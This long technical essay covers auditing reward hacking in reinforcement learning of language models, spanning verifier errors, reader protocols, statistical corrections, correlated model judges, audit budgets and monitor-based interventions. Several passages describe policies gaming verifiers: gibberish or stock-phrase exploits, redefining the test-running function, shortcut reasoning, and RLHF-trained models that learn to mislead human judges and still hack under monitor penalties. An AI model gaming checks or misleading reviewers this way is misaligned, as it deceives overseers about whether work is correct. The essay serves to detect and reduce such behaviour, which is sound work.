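Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, lets users summarise, cluster and search transcripts. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* describes how Docent revealed a fault in InterCode, a benchmark used to assess cybersecurity risks: agents were calling software packages missing from the test environment. After Transluce added the packages, GPT-4o's solve rate rose from 68.6% to 78%. The fault had made the model look less capable than it was, as a verifier does when it rejects correct answers. Transluce says that customers use Docent to monitor reinforcement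 learning rollouts, among other things, but gives no results for this use. Its documentation page *Search and clustering* no longer recommends those two functions as the main way to work, and directs users to a plugin with which a coding agent plans the analysis.

Groups that look meaningful may not help a reader. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a model they had trained to play the board game Diplomacy. They used several automatic methods to describe how its behaviour changed, for example that it switched between languages more often. Three experts rated many of the descriptions as clear and worth exploring. The researchers then gave language models two short samples, one from early and one from late in training, and asked which came later. Descriptions built from groups of related internal features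 improved the answers in 26 of 29 cases, but descriptions that a language model had written from summaries did so in only 3 of 14. In tests with people, most of the descriptions written by a language model were not usable, and even some internal features that had seemed helpful could be worse than useless.

Auditors can test their own groupings in a similar way. If they find no more accepted errors by reading rollouts from new groups than by reading the same number of random rollouts, the grouping is not worth the effort.

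### Errors with an ordinary form

Choosing rollouts by the form of the answer would miss the error that Xin found in one checker, which accepts off-by-one answers when the reference is 10,000 or larger. The answers 10,000 and 10,001 have the same form, since both are five-digit integers in one box and both match the type of the reference. Across references of all sizes, the checker accepted 16% of the off-by-one answers it judged. Its tolerance would allow errors of up to about 100 when the reference is a million.

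A program can catch this error by listing every rewarded rollout in which the answer and the reference are different integers. Decimals need more care because some problems allow rounding. Neither this comparison nor the table of forms reveals a wrong reference answer, such as the one to the counting problem that omits zero.

New forms can also be harmless changes of style, which are common in training. If a policy trained with math-verify learns to drop the full stop after its answers, the table of forms will show a large shift even though the mathematics is the same. Exploits such as single symbols, gibberish or stock phrases also appear as new forms, and auditors can distinguish them from changes of style only by reading the rollouts.

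Auditors can save effort by keeping a list of answer forms they have already checked and found harmless. They should still read a few new rollouts in each listed form later in the run, because the policy can learn to put wrong answers in a form that once contained only correct ones.

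## How readers judge a rollout and how often they are wrong

However auditors choose rollouts, a person has to decide whether each one is correct. Readers miss some errors and flag some correct work. When exploits are rare, even a few false flags can outnumber the real findings. A fixed procedure reduces these mistakes, and auditors who know their readers' error rates can correct for the rest.

### A reading protocol

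1. Hide the verdict. Someone other than the reader removes the reward, the group's pass rate and the reference answer. If every rollout in the batch earned reward, readers already know the verdict, so the batch should include some rejected rollouts.
2. Check the final answer. The reader solves the problem before looking at the rollout's working, because fluent working can lead a reader into the same mistake.
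3. Check the reference answer. If it differs from the reader's own answer, a second person solves the problem.
4. Read the reasoning, and redo the calculations on which the argument depends.
5. Choose a label and write one sentence naming the step that decided it.

The table applies five labels to the problem of counting the whole numbers from 0 to 10,000, where the right answer is 10,001.

| Label | Example | Counts towards the hacked share, q? |
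|---|---|---|
| Correct | The rollout counts both ends and answers 10,001 | No |
| Accepted error | It answers 10,002, and a loose tolerance accepts this | Yes |
| Right answer by invalid reasoning | It guesses 10,001 because answers near round numbers look typical | No, but record it |
| Wrong reference answer | It answers 10,000, which matches a stored answer of 10,000 | Yes, and someone should repair the problem |
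| Undecidable | The problem says "natural numbers", which may or may not include zero | Report separately |

Readers can't label a rollout "accepted error" because that label depends on the verifier's verdict, which they can't see. They write "wrong answer" instead, and a program adds the reward afterwards. When some cases are undecidable, q has a range. If readers find 6 errors and 9 undecidable cases in 300 rewarded rollouts, the observed share of errors lies between 2% and 5%.

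Zouak and colleagues audited a verifier that checks counterexamples to conjectures that are supposed to be false. They found that one stored conjecture was true, and that the verifier had rejected the policy's correct answer that no counterexample existed. They also noticed rejected answers with sound mathematics but faulty Python. They couldn't estimate how common these were because only 9 of the 76 rejections had written comments.

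Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, describe a solution that included the claim that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime, though the number was 23² × 1,867. A model judge accepted the claim, but a human expert did the arithmetic and found that it was false. The experts also found that about 3% of the sampled benchmark problems had wrong reference answers or conditions that nothing could satisfy.

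### Right answers reached by invalid reasoning

Readers disagree about the third label because it depends on what the reward is for. A lucky guess that earns reward is not a hack if engineers only want correct final answers, but it should not have earned reward if they want the policy to learn to derive answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) notes that verifiers of final answers in mathematics and code cannot supply ground truth about why a model reached its answer.

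Ren and colleagues call a right answer of this kind a "solution hack" and define it by three tests:

- The shortcut replaces an essential step that the problem is meant to test.
- It bypasses the intended skill, rather than using that skill in an unfamiliar way.
- The reasoning does not establish the answer independently, and shows only that the answer fits some of the conditions.

Whether a method is legitimate or a shortcut depends on how the solution uses it. Checking every possible case proves a result, but checking a few and assuming that the pattern continues does not. One model had to find the longest tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. It stated a formula as known, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted 1,038 without showing that the formula held in general.

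The researchers collected answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from three finished models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They selected 300 solutions, 101 of them in mathematics, and deliberately included many that a model judge had flagged. Experts with PhDs labelled the solutions without seeing the judge's verdict, then reviewed their own labels. They classed 45.9% of the mathematics solutions as shortcuts, but the sample contained so many flagged solutions that this figure cannot be used to estimate how common shortcuts are.

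The experts' labels were then used to calibrate a panel of three model judges. Across the three subjects, the panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions, missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. On a larger set of problems, it flagged 0.5% of mathematics solutions at the easy level, 38.3% at competition level and 41.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Among the answers counted as correct on the harder problems, the panel flagged between 8.2% and 44.1%, depending on which model wrote them.

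Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds, because the panel missed shortcuts more often than it wrongly flagged clean solutions. But the rates are lower bounds only where shortcuts are common. The published percentages imply that in mathematics the panel caught 34 of 45 shortcuts and wrongly flagged 9 of 53 clean solutions. With those error rates, the panel would underestimate the share of shortcuts only if the true share were above about 41%. If the true share were 10%, it would flag about 23% of solutions. The panel flagged very few solutions to easy problems, which suggests that false flags are much rarer there, so auditors can't apply error rates measured at one difficulty to problems of another.

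Readers can also disagree about how to apply the definition. One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested odd numbers near 200,162 for primality and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a shortcut, partly because the model verified only that the product matched. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so a matching product of six confirmed primes proves the answer, and a reader could reasonably label the solution correct.

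The study's check of final answers is too loose for an audit of accepted errors. It counts a numerical answer as correct if it is within 5% of the reference, so it would accept 10,400 for 10,000. Some of the answers the study counts as right may therefore be wrong. Auditors should first check whether the final answer is exactly correct, then report the share with invalid reasoning separately so that readers can include it or leave it out.

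Written rules help with borderline cases. After comparing the judge's labels with the experts', the researchers added rules such as that an openly skipped step is still a skipped step, that citing an equation is not deriving it, and that a failed check counts against a solution that dismisses it as rounding. They also added exemptions, such as that an honest mistake is not a fabrication and that a solution may use an estimate if it says so. Stricter wording can make a judge flag too many solutions. Under the tightened rules, GPT-5.2 flagged 73% of the solutions used for development.

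### How first-pass labels changed in an audit of code

Labels can change substantially even when readers follow written rules. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) documents this for code, where the final answer is a program and the verifier runs tests on it.

Zhang trained the small coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP dataset. One set of runs rewarded programs that passed the original tests, about three per task. The other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task from a companion project, MBPP+. The settings were otherwise the same, with five random seeds, 400 training steps and groups of eight rollouts.

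About 15% of the rollouts rewarded under the original tests, 2,821 in all, failed the additional tests. Any of these could be an incorrect program that the original tests had accepted. But a program can also fail because a test is wrong or uses an input that the task does not allow, because the task and the test follow different conventions, or because the program runs out of time or memory. Someone therefore had to decide which failures came from incorrect programs.

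Zhang first tried checking small samples. In a blind reading of 24 rollouts, 8 verdicts depended on properties of the tests and not on scoring errors, so Zhang discarded the check. In a second check, closer examination showed that 6 of 20 programs labelled genuinely wrong did not deserve the label. Zhang then replaced sampling with a review of all 2,821 rollouts under written rules for individual tasks, each signed by a human adjudicator.

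The rules went through four signed versions, and Zhang reports the share judged genuinely wrong at three stages.

| Stage | Share judged genuinely wrong | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| First signed rules | 68.84% | about 1,942 |
| Intermediate rules | 59.91% | about 1,690 |
| Final rules | 47.57% | 1,342 |

About 600 of the 1,942 rollouts first labelled wrong (31%) later lost that label. The rate in the failed check was similar, at 6 in 20, but a sample that small is compatible with any rate from 12% to 54%. If the final labels are right, only about 69% of the first-pass "wrong" labels were correct.

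The final labels could also be mistaken. Each new rule could only excuse programs, so revising the rules could not raise the share judged to have errors, but a rule that excused too much would make that share too low. One person made all the rulings, and nobody else labelled the rollouts independently. Language models did much of the other work, including running the analyses and drafting the paper, and a second family of models cross-checked some of the results.

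The mislabelled rollouts were concentrated in certain tasks. In the final labels, the average share of genuinely wrong programs is 80.8% if every task counts equally but 47.57% if every rollout does, because some tasks have many excused rollouts. This clustering also makes the 47.57% figure less certain than you would expect from so many rollouts, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%.

The same thing can happen in mathematics. A reader who assumes that the natural numbers start at 1, on a problem where they start at 0, will mislabel every rollout. Reading more rollouts will not reveal the mistake. A second reader should therefore begin with the problem and its reference answer, and check one rollout from each problem before rereading any of the others.

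The revisions also lower the estimated hacked share, q, from about 10% under the first rules to 7% under the final ones. Each estimate is the 15% multiplied by the share judged genuinely wrong. Neither includes wrong programs that passed both sets of tests, because nobody read those.

On 292 held-out tasks, the runs with more tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead in accuracy, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Accuracy barely differed even though the runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward and close to half of the disputed rollouts were wrong.

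The accuracy figures could not have revealed the labelling problem, because they come from automatic tests and would be the same whether 69% or 48% of the disputed rollouts were wrong. They also do not show that accepted errors are harmless in general. In 11.9% of the groups with any rewarded rollout, every rewarded rollout failed the additional tests, so all the positive advantage went to suspect programs. Even so, training did not make these errors more common, and the untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Zhang's result covers small models and short runs, and five seeds are too few to reliably detect a difference much smaller than about 1.5 points.

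The final shares for two other models were 45.37% and 62.78%. The higher share, for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, comes from the least thoroughly audited labels. It might fall with further auditing, given how far the first model's share fell during revision.

Engineers could predict which tasks would produce most of the disputed rollouts. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the original model and marked the tasks where some programs passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. During training, 45.9% of rewarded rollouts on the marked tasks failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. In a mathematics run, engineers could compare the verifier with a stricter checker in the same way and settle the rules for the affected problems before the main audit.

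### Correcting for reader error

Suppose accepted errors make up 1% of rewarded rollouts, and a reader catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the correct rollouts. In 300 readings, the reader will on average catch 2.7 of about 3 accepted errors and wrongly flag about 5.9 of the 297 correct rollouts. Only about 31% of the flags are right, and the flag rate of 2.9% is nearly three times the true share of accepted errors.

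If s is the share of accepted errors that the reader catches and f the share of correct rollouts that the reader wrongly flags, the expected flag rate r is

r = s × q + f × (1 − q)

Solving for q gives the correction, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

q = (r − f) / (s − f)

Here, (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, which recovers the true 1%. In a small audit, the corrected estimate is very uncertain. With 300 readings, its standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, which is larger than q. If the reader flags only five rollouts, the formula gives −0.4%, which auditors should report as zero with an upper limit. To reduce the standard error to 0.25 points, they would need about 5,800 readings, compared with about 1,600 if the reader made no mistakes.

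If auditors read different numbers of rollouts from each stratum, they should correct each stratum's result before weighting it. Readers may make more mistakes on hard problems, so each stratum may need its own values of s and f.

A second reading is more useful than the correction for finding exploits. Suppose another reader with the same error rates checks only the flagged rollouts, about 3% of the total, and auditors keep a flag only if both readers agree. If the two readers make mistakes independently, about 95% of the remaining flags are right, but the share of accepted errors caught falls from 90% to 81%. The gain is smaller if both readers misunderstand the same problem in the same way.

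Auditors can measure s and f by adding rollouts whose status they already know. They can adapt the rewrites Xin used to test verifiers, because nobody has to judge whether the rewritten answers are right. To test a reader, an auditor could change the final answer and the last few lines of a correct rollout, or rewrite only the answer and leave the solution intact.

Suppose a reader catches 90 of 100 planted errors and wrongly flags 4 of 200 correct rollouts. The exact 95% intervals are 82% to 95% for the catch rate s and 0.5% to 5.0% for the false-flag rate f. If the reader flags 2.9% of the audited rollouts, the estimate of q, the share that are wrong, is about 1%. The uncertainty in s moves this estimate only between 0.9% and 1.1%, but the uncertainty in f moves it from below zero to 2.6%. When exploits are rare, auditors should therefore plant many more correct rollouts than wrong ones.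 Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, because the altered ending may not fit the earlier working, and the measured s would then be too high.

A different correction works when experts can reread part of the sample. Ren and colleagues estimate the true share as

share = a × g + b × (1 − g)

where g is the share of solutions flagged in the first reading, a is the fraction of flagged solutions that experts confirm and b is the fraction of unflagged ones that experts find to be shortcuts. For their first model judge in mathematics, a was 76.5%, b was 14.0% and g was about 31%, which gives 33%. They report about 37%, having made the calculation separately for each model.

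When errors are rare, the unflagged rollouts limit the precision of this method. Suppose a first reader flags 86 of 3,000 rollouts and an expert confirms errors in 27, or 0.9% of the total. If the expert also rereads 200 unflagged rollouts and finds no errors, then by the rule of three, up to about 1.5% of the unflagged rollouts could still be wrong.

### Agreement between readers

Two readers can disagree even when they follow the same rules. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement beyond what chance would produce:

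κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When errors are rare, raw agreement is a poor measure of whether readers flag the same rollouts. Suppose two readers each catch 90% of accepted errors and wrongly flag 2% of correct rollouts, and their mistakes are independent. If 1% of rollouts are accepted errors (q = 1%), the readers would agree on 96% of rollouts, mostly because both pass nearly everything, but their kappa would be only 0.27. If half of the rollouts were accepted errors, the same readers would agree on 89%, with a kappa of 0.78. A kappa from a balanced test set is therefore a poor predictor of how often two readers will flag the same rollouts in a real audit.

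The audits of rewarded code, counterexamples and wrong methods do not measure agreement between people. Zhang relied on one adjudicator, and a single author labelled all 177 decisions in Zouak and colleagues' study. Ren and colleagues employed 21 experts, but only one labelled each solution. An expert who reviews their own labels can catch slips but is likely to repeat a misunderstanding.

Huang and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.93 between GPT-4o and human annotators, but only for matching answers to a given target. Judging a method is harder. The first judge used by Ren and colleagues, based on Gemini, had a kappa of 0.62 with the experts in mathematics and 0.16 with those in chemistry. Under a later set of instructions, Gemini and Claude had a kappa of 0.81 with each other. That is weak evidence that their labels are right, because two models can agree closely while both differ from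 the experts.

Agreement on the type of mistake is even lower. The first judge and the experts both identified 67 solutions as shortcuts, but they agreed on the kind of shortcut in fewer than half of these, with a kappa of 0.21. A total count of errors is therefore probably more reliable than its breakdown by cause, and auditors should discuss disputed cases before using the breakdown to repair a verifier.

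### Wrong answers that people find harder to spot

Training can make a model's errors harder for people to recognise. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects what people are likely to approve of. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge programs written for coding tasks or answers to questions about long texts. After training, the models convinced people more often but were not correct more often. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by about 18 percentage points for the programs and 24 for the answers.

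The result applies less directly to mathematics runs with a rule-based verifier, because convincing prose doesn't raise the reward there, though it can with a model judge. In Su's question-answering run, the policy learned to add headings and fabricated context, which could also mislead a person. The risk increases if engineers turn auditors' labels into rewards, since training would then favour errors that auditors miss.

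More recent work has examined how hard it is for models to recognise errors. Zhang cites a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that stronger models' errors are harder for verifiers to detect in mathematics and other subjects. Zhang also asked frontier models to separate accepted errors from correct programs by reading the code without running it. The table gives each reader's AUC (0.5 is chance).

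| Reader | Errors from the small trained models | The reader's own errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.96 | not comparable |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.89 to 0.90 | 0.62 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 0.79 | 0.64 |

DeepSeek and MiMo scored about as low when reading each other's programs as when reading their own. The stronger models' errors seem harder to recognise whichever model reads them, so bias towards their own programs is probably not the main cause. But the comparison uses different sets of programs, and most of the accepted errors had no correct program for the same task, so the readers may partly have been recognising tasks with weak tests. The experiment also included no human readers or mathematics, so it does not show how much harder people would find the errors of a stronger mathematics policy.

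As a remedy, Zhang proposes combining readers who are likely to make different mistakes, including people and different families of models, and replacing judgement with calculation where possible. In mathematics, a reader can often substitute a proposed solution into the original equation or count small cases with a program. The rollout's persuasiveness does not affect these checks, but the reader still has to confirm that the calculation answers the question.

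### What laboratories disclose

Anthropic has published reviews of training behaviour in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 has a section of about two pages called "Reinforcement learning behavior review". A June 2026 card includes a "Training-data review" of about three pages in its alignment assessment.

According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand of that model's training transcripts with recursive-summarisation tools, which summarise transcripts and then summarise the summaries. That is far more than people could read. If an exploit occurred once in 10,000 rollouts, 300,000 transcripts would contain about 30 examples. But a summary may omit the detail that makes an answer wrong, such as a missing zero in a count. Outsiders also can't treat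 the number of transcripts as a number of human judgements, so the rule of three does not give an upper limit on q.

Research papers describe much smaller human reviews, and those by Zouak, Wu, Xu and their colleagues did not cover rewarded training rollouts. Zhang's review did, but it took place after the runs had produced the rollouts and relied on rules revised over several rounds. Auditors who read during a run have to act on first-pass labels.

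## What an audit costs and what its labels are good for

Auditors who read during a run work to a budget, which limits how many labels they can produce. The weekly cost is

cost = a × n × (1 + d) × t × w

where a is the number of audits per week, n the number of rollouts in each, d the share that a second person also reads, t the hours per reading and w the hourly rate.

### What 40 reader-hours a week can detect

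The times and prices here are assumptions. An answer-only check, in which the reader solves the problem and compares final answers, takes 4 minutes. A full-reasoning check takes 20 minutes. Readers cost $60 an hour, and a second reader repeats 20% of the checks. Hard competition problems could take far longer.

| | Answer-only check | Full-reasoning check |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts read in 40 hours | 500 | 100 |
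| Cost per rollout, with second readings | $4.80 | $24 |
| Smallest hacked share found with 95% chance | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Cost of a 95% chance if the share is 1% | about $1,400 | about $7,200 |
| Cost of a 95% chance if the share is 0.1% | about $14,400 | about $71,900 |

Both columns assume that auditors recognise every accepted error. If they miss one in ten, the detectable shares rise to about 0.7% and 3.3%. Auditors also need to read some rejected rollouts and some planted ones. If these take up a fifth of the readings, 400 or 80 rewarded rollouts remain, and the detectable shares are about 0.7% and 3.7%.

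Checking only the final answer is the better use of time for finding wrong answers that were accepted, because the label depends only on that answer. Auditors need to read the full rollout to find right answers reached by invalid reasoning, and doing so also helps explain how an exploit works. A team with 40 hours could spend 30 checking 375 answers and 10 reading 25 of the suspicious-looking rollouts in full.

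How the hours are spread over the week also matters. Suppose an exploit makes up 0.1% of rewarded rollouts on Monday and doubles every day. Five daily audits of 100 answers have a 50% chance of finding it by Wednesday and a 96% chance by Friday. A single audit of 500 answers has a 39% chance if done on Monday. On Friday it would almost certainly find the exploit, but the exploit would have had four more days to grow. Daily audits also require more preparation, because someone has to draw each sample and hide the verdicts. At two hours per audit, this would take 10 of the 40 hours.

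Even 500 readings a week cover a very small fraction of a run's rollouts, since a single training step with 100 problems and eight rollouts per problem produces 800.

### Letting a model read first

In two-stage reading, a model reads many rollouts and flags the suspicious ones. People then read the flagged rollouts and a random sample of the rest.

The random sample is necessary because the flags contain no information about what the model missed. Suppose a model reads 20,000 rewarded rollouts and flags 200, and people confirm 10 of them. Those 10 might be the only accepted errors, which would make q 0.05%. Or the model might have missed 990 others that use an exploit it cannot recognise, which would make q 5%. The flags and the human verdicts on them would be the same in both cases.

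If people read m randomly chosen rollouts that the model passed and find no errors, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the error rate among all passed rollouts is at most about 3/m. This bound doesn't depend on how many rollouts the model checked.

With a budget of 500 answer checks, auditors could read all 200 rollouts the model flagged and 300 of those it passed. Suppose an exploit appears in 0.1% of the 20,000 rollouts and the model flags half of these cases. The flagged rollouts then include about 10 real cases, so auditors will almost certainly find the exploit, compared with a 39% chance if they read 500 randomly chosen rollouts. If the model never flags the exploit, auditors can find it only among the 300 passed rollouts, and their chance is 26%, lower than with random reading.

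A model that wrongly flags 5% of correct rollouts would produce about 1,000 flags, twice what the readers can check. The readers can then check a random sample of the flags and weight the results as they would for any other stratum.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) used two-stage reading on coding agents in *EvilGenie*. They flagged a solution if any of five model judges marked it as suspicious, if it passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, or if the agent had edited the test files. People reviewed every flagged solution and spot-checked some of the others. The researchers assumed the remaining solutions were clean and describe their count of hacks as a lower bound.

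### How well models read

Gabor and colleagues compared individual judges with the human verdicts on 308 solutions. GPT-4.1 missed two hacks and wrongly flagged two solutions, all on problems whose tests were faulty or rejected valid answers. It made no known mistakes on the other problems. But the published rates imply that those problems produced only four hacks, and catching all four is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 40%. Also, a hack that none of the methods flagged would count as a miss only if a spot check happened to find it.

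People can find hacks that a model judge has passed. One researcher had used a model judge to filter a set of 146 coding examples that was supposed to contain no hacks. The researcher then read many of them by hand, looking more closely at those whose reasoning contained words such as "incorrect" or "test", and found two or three solutions the judge had missed that were written to fit particular test cases. Reading all 146 at 4 minutes each would take about ten hours.

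Adding judges helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. The models classified how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The design effect applies to judges as it does to rollouts from one group, so the nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At the same average correlation, no number of judges would be equivalent to more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 independent votes.

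All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

These figures may overstate the problem for mathematics. If the annotators' majority label is debatable, nine models that share a reasonable alternative reading count as nine correlated errors. Final answers in mathematics are usually less open to interpretation. But Kohli found about two effective votes on a different task, in which judges chose the better of two responses.

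Newer judges are more accurate but share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. The models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Using different companies' models didn't help much. The average correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models.

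Mistakes that judges share matter for screening because an accepted error goes undetected only if every judge passes it. Suppose two judges each miss 30% of accepted errors. Both would miss 9% if their misses were independent, but about 21% if their misses had a correlation of 0.56.

Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open-weight ones. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the open-weight judges made more mistakes, and on this dataset the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three newest models alone. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. The random part of a human audit can supply those labels.

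A model may recognise that a run contains an exploit more reliably than it can judge each rollout. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe an automated auditor that flagged all six runs in which a policy had learned to exploit a bias planted in its judge. They also cite a detector for hacks by coding agents. Its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it compared ten transcripts at a time, but it still missed most hacks that depended on the meaning of the code.

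### Repairs that follow from a label

A single label that leads to a repair can be worth much more than the $4.80 it costs, because the repair applies to every later rollout.

If one of the checker's rules is at fault, engineers can often fix it in minutes. For example, a checker that accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000 would stop doing so if it compared whole numbers exactly.

Model judges are harder to repair. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers retrained a judge on the strings that had fooled it. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses on two datasets happened again. But a fresh search produced strings that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time, so auditors still had a reason to keep reading rollouts.

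Greater verifier accuracy alone may do little to improve the trained policy. One verifier in the survey was far more accurate than math-verify on a fixed set of answers but improved the policy by only 0.8 points. Engineers should therefore prioritize errors that are becoming more common.

When a problem's stored reference answer is wrong, a reader who has solved the problem can supply a new one. If the problem comes up ten times in training, with eight rollouts each time, that one check corrects the reward for 80 rollouts. If readers can't agree on what a problem means, engineers can drop it.

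Gupta and Joshi report on a study that replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were replaced and by 9.8 points when all were. Rechecking the references was the only remedy that worked. A correction based on error rates failed even when the researchers supplied the true rates.

Engineers can save each error the verifier accepted as a test that future versions must reject. They should also save correct answers in unusual forms, so that a stricter verifier doesn't start rejecting them. In Zhang's study of leaky code tests, repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded rollouts. Another study in the survey used an automated loop to repair 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for a total of $3.60. We can't infer a price for mathematics from this,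 because the loop could check its repairs by running the code.

Engineers can also use labels to find when an exploit began and choose an earlier checkpoint to restart from. Suppose they have saved 16 checkpoints and the last contains the exploit. Auditors read 50 rewarded rollouts from a checkpoint halfway through the run, then move earlier if they find the exploit and later if they don't. Four rounds, or 200 rollouts, are enough to locate the first checkpoint at which the exploit is common. At 4.8 minutes per rollout, this takes 16 hours. Fifty readings have a 95% chance of showing an exploit only if it appears in at least 6% of rewarded rollouts, so engineers should restart from a checkpoint somewhat earlier than the one the search finds. If the exploit has a recognisable form, such as an empty box, a program can count it in every checkpoint's rollouts instead.

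Rolling a run back helps only if engineers also repair the verifier, since the policy could otherwise learn the exploit again. Occasional use of a better verifier may not be enough. In experiments with trigger words such as "python", Gupta and Joshi report that using a perfect verifier on every tenth step kept some runs from stalling, although they still learned slowly. Preventing the worst collapses required a perfect verifier on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

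### Projected audit correction

Labels can also change the training update directly. Moya and colleagues proved that no correction based on the training log alone is guaranteed to work. They designed a correction that uses audit labels, called projected audit correction, and tested it on their digit-replacement task.

Each prompt in that task has six digits, all 1 or 2, and a rule that replaces each digit with a pair of digits. If the rule turns 1 into 12 and 2 into 21, the input 122112 becomes 122121121221. Copying the faulty hint in the prompt still earns full reward, because the hint ends in 21 and the verifier checks only that ending.

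One round of training works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight responses to each of two prompts, and the verifier scores all 16.
2. The algorithm selects each accepted response for audit with probability ρ. A program that knows the full answer labels it correct or wrong.
3. Each wrong response found this way counts as 1/ρ accepted errors, to make up for those that the audit skipped. All other responses count as zero.
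4. From these counts, the algorithm estimates h, the direction in which a change to the policy's parameters would raise the probability of accepted errors fastest. From the rewards, it estimates g, the same direction for acceptance.
5. It removes the part of h that points along g, which leaves v = h − (g·h / ‖g‖²) g.
6. It makes the ordinary GRPO update and then moves the parameters a short distance against v.

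The fifth step is the projection. Suppose the policy had only two parameters, with g = (1, 0) and h = (1, 1). Moving against h would reduce accepted errors but would also reduce acceptance, including acceptance of correct answers. The projection gives v = (0, 1), and moving against v reduces accepted errors while leaving acceptance unchanged, at least for a small step. Because every accepted response is either correct or wrong, accepted correct responses must then increase by as much as accepted wrong ones decrease.

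The starting policy answered correctly 30.5% of the time, and plain GRPO cut this to 2.2% while acceptance rose to 99.4%. The table shows the share of correct responses, averaged over five runs, when training used audit labels.

| Correction | All accepted responses audited | Half audited | A quarter audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| With projection | 97.2% | 93.9% | 95.2% |
| Without projection | 98.4% | 97.2% | 96.1% |

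Auditing half of the responses gave a lower figure than auditing a quarter, but results varied by several points between runs, so the difference could be due to chance. The projection helped earlier in training but did not improve the final result. After five rounds with full auditing, 85.0% of responses were correct with the projection, compared with 65.6% without it.

All of these labels came from a program that had the correct answers. People could have produced that many labels, about 293 per run under full auditing and 72 when the algorithm audited a quarter. But each run produced only 320 responses, and people could not audit anywhere near the same fraction of a real run.

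Suppose a mathematics run takes 1,000 steps in a week and rewards 400 rollouts per step. Auditing a quarter of the rewarded rollouts would take 100,000 readings, or almost 6,700 hours at 4 minutes each. The budget of 500 readings would cover 0.125% of them. Each accepted error that readers found would then have to count as 800. If q were 10%, readers would find one about every 20 steps, so most updates would get no correction and a few would get a very large one. A correct solution that a reader wrongly flagged would get the same weight as a real error. Training would also have to wait for the readers, because the method applies the labels to the same responses that produced the update.

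Readers can't avoid this by auditing the same small set of responses throughout. Moya and colleagues fixed the set in advance in a simulation with a small neural network, and accepted errors remained common when the set covered only a small part of them.

### Penalising or dropping detected hacks

A simpler approach is to penalise rollouts in which a monitor detects a hack, or to drop them from the update. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested both on Qwen3-4B with automatic monitors, which were either model judges or probes that read the policy's internal activations. Their tasks were coding, medical chat and writing biographies, so the results may not carry over to mathematics.

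In the coding task, the policy could pass the tests by redefining the function that ran them. Without a monitor, all ten runs learned to do this. When a monitor's detections reduced the reward, most runs still learned to do it, although the main judge had classified 86% of examples correctly before training.

Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that make random mistakes by flipping some of the true labels. The simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or beat the real ones, because random mistakes leave the policy nothing to exploit.

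A monitor with 90% accuracy can be enough to make hacking earn less reward than honest attempts. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. A hack therefore earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average. Honest attempts passed about 35% of the time and were wrongly flagged 10% of the time, so they earned an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

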